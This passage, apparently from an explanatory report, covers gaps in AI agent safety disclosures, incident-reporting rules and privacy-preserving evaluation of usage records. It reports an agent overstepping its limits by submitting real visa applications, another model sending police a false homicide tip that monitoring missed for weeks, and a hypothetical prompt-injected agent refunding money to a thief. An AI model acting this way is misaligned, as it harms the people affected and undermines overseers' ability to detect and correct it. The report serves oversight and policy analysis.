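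The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had their own formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a blog summary, reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and that there was no evidence of independent testing for 23.

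Missing documents don't prove that a company ran no tests. The AI Agent Index reports that companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and four gave substantive comments. Some of the companies that didn't respond may have good results they keep private, but customers can't tell them from companies that never tested anything.

A system card from the model's developer can't fill this gap, because the developer may never have tested the scaffold. This matters more as agents get more freedom. The researchers found that workplace agents act much more independently once companies deploy them than during design, and that browser agents allow little intervention during a task. Leon Staufer of Cambridge said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) that agents had become much more autonomous over the past year, "but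 we don't see more information on the safety of these systems." The Index is now a year out of date, so some companies may have improved since.

### Who has to report a failure?

If companies publish little in advance, the public depends on them to report what goes wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form didn't load, the model found the real one (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

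The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force told Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, but members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). For now, reporting therefore seems to be more a government expectation than a legal duty.

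A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guidance that defines a control incident. The agencies also want developers to record near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. They ask developers to share information about incidents and near-misses with the government and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

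California and the EU have binding rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the think tank GovAI, uses the Hugging Face attack to show their limits. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

| Source of the duty | Legal force | What it leaves out |
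|---|---|---|
| US task force's demand | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty | Details of the process, which Michael still has to design |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Actions caused by prompt injection; the main audience is developers and testers |
| California's law | Mandatory above a threshold | The Hugging Face attack, according to state officials |
| EU rules | Mandatory | Independent investigation, and routine sharing of lessons with other developers |

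These gaps are a particular problem for agents in use. Suppose a shop's customer service agent reads an email with a hidden instruction and refunds $5,000 to a thief. The agencies' practices wouldn't treat this primarily as a control incident, though it might count under Michael's system, which is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks. But the shop knows about the missing money, the company that built the agent knows what permissions it had, and the model's developer may have the record of what the model wrote. Each might reasonably expect one of the others to report it.

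A duty to report also can't help until someone notices the failure. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to detect this, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. Anthropic then told the police in early October. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have saved at most a few days, because monitoring had failed to catch the tip for the first ten weeks. The same article reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of its breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model.

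The people an agent affects may notice sooner. TechRadar argues that they should keep their own access logs, which the agent can't rewrite, and treat the agent's account of its actions as a claim to check. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set up channels for outside reports and to coordinate with affected parties, so TechRadar's complaint that the federal guidance neglects victims is only partly fair. But a victim can use those channels only after working out whose agent it was. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator and rules on which records developers must keep, both of which the investigators of the Australian case lacked.

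Fear of lawsuits may keep reports short. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, and other coverage has not yet confirmed its news item. Such protection would probably lead to more reports, but if too broad, it could also shield companies that ignored clear warnings.

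MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is updating its general guidance on responding to security incidents and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI systems. That section could cover an agent that does harm without a security breach, such as one that deletes the wrong files while acting within its permissions.

### Inspecting usage without exposing customers

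Incident reports cover only the failures that companies find and disclose. To estimate how often agents fail, an outsider would need to search ordinary usage records, which contain customers' code, emails and business secrets.

One solution is for the developer to run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and share only the result. For example, an evaluator might write a program that counts the sessions last month in which an agent used a password nobody had given it. The developer would run it and return only the total. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, supports this by letting researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

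Even totals can reveal something about a customer if the group is small enough. A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, but the noise is a particular problem for safety research. An error of about ten barely affects a count of 10,000 ordinary sessions but would hide three serious failures. An evaluator looking for rare events would need a different privacy arrangement, such as permission to read the few suspicious records in a secure room.

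The evaluator must also trust that the developer ran the program on all the records. Planting known examples among the records, as in a test of a monitor, would help show whether the program detects the behaviour it is counting.

A secure enclave, the same kind of sealed environment that attestation uses, could reduce the need for trust. Both sides put their secrets inside, the hardware confirms which program is running, and only the agreed result comes out. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes work on this by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and AISI. However, the enclave can't prove that the developer supplied complete records.

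So far, the public trials have protected models and test questions. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial that OpenMined claims was the first of its kind. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator doesn't see the model's secrets and the developer doesn't see the test. This addresses the worry that developers might train on the questions, but it provides no information about customers.

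CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators increasingly want to predict how systems will behave in real deployments, but that real or sensitive data is hard to access. Customers' agent records would be an example of such data, but the announcement doesn't mention them and gives no results. No developer is publicly known to have let an outsider run even a simple count across its customers' agent sessions. The software for this largely exists, so the main obstacle is probably that no law or agreement requires developers to allow such a count.
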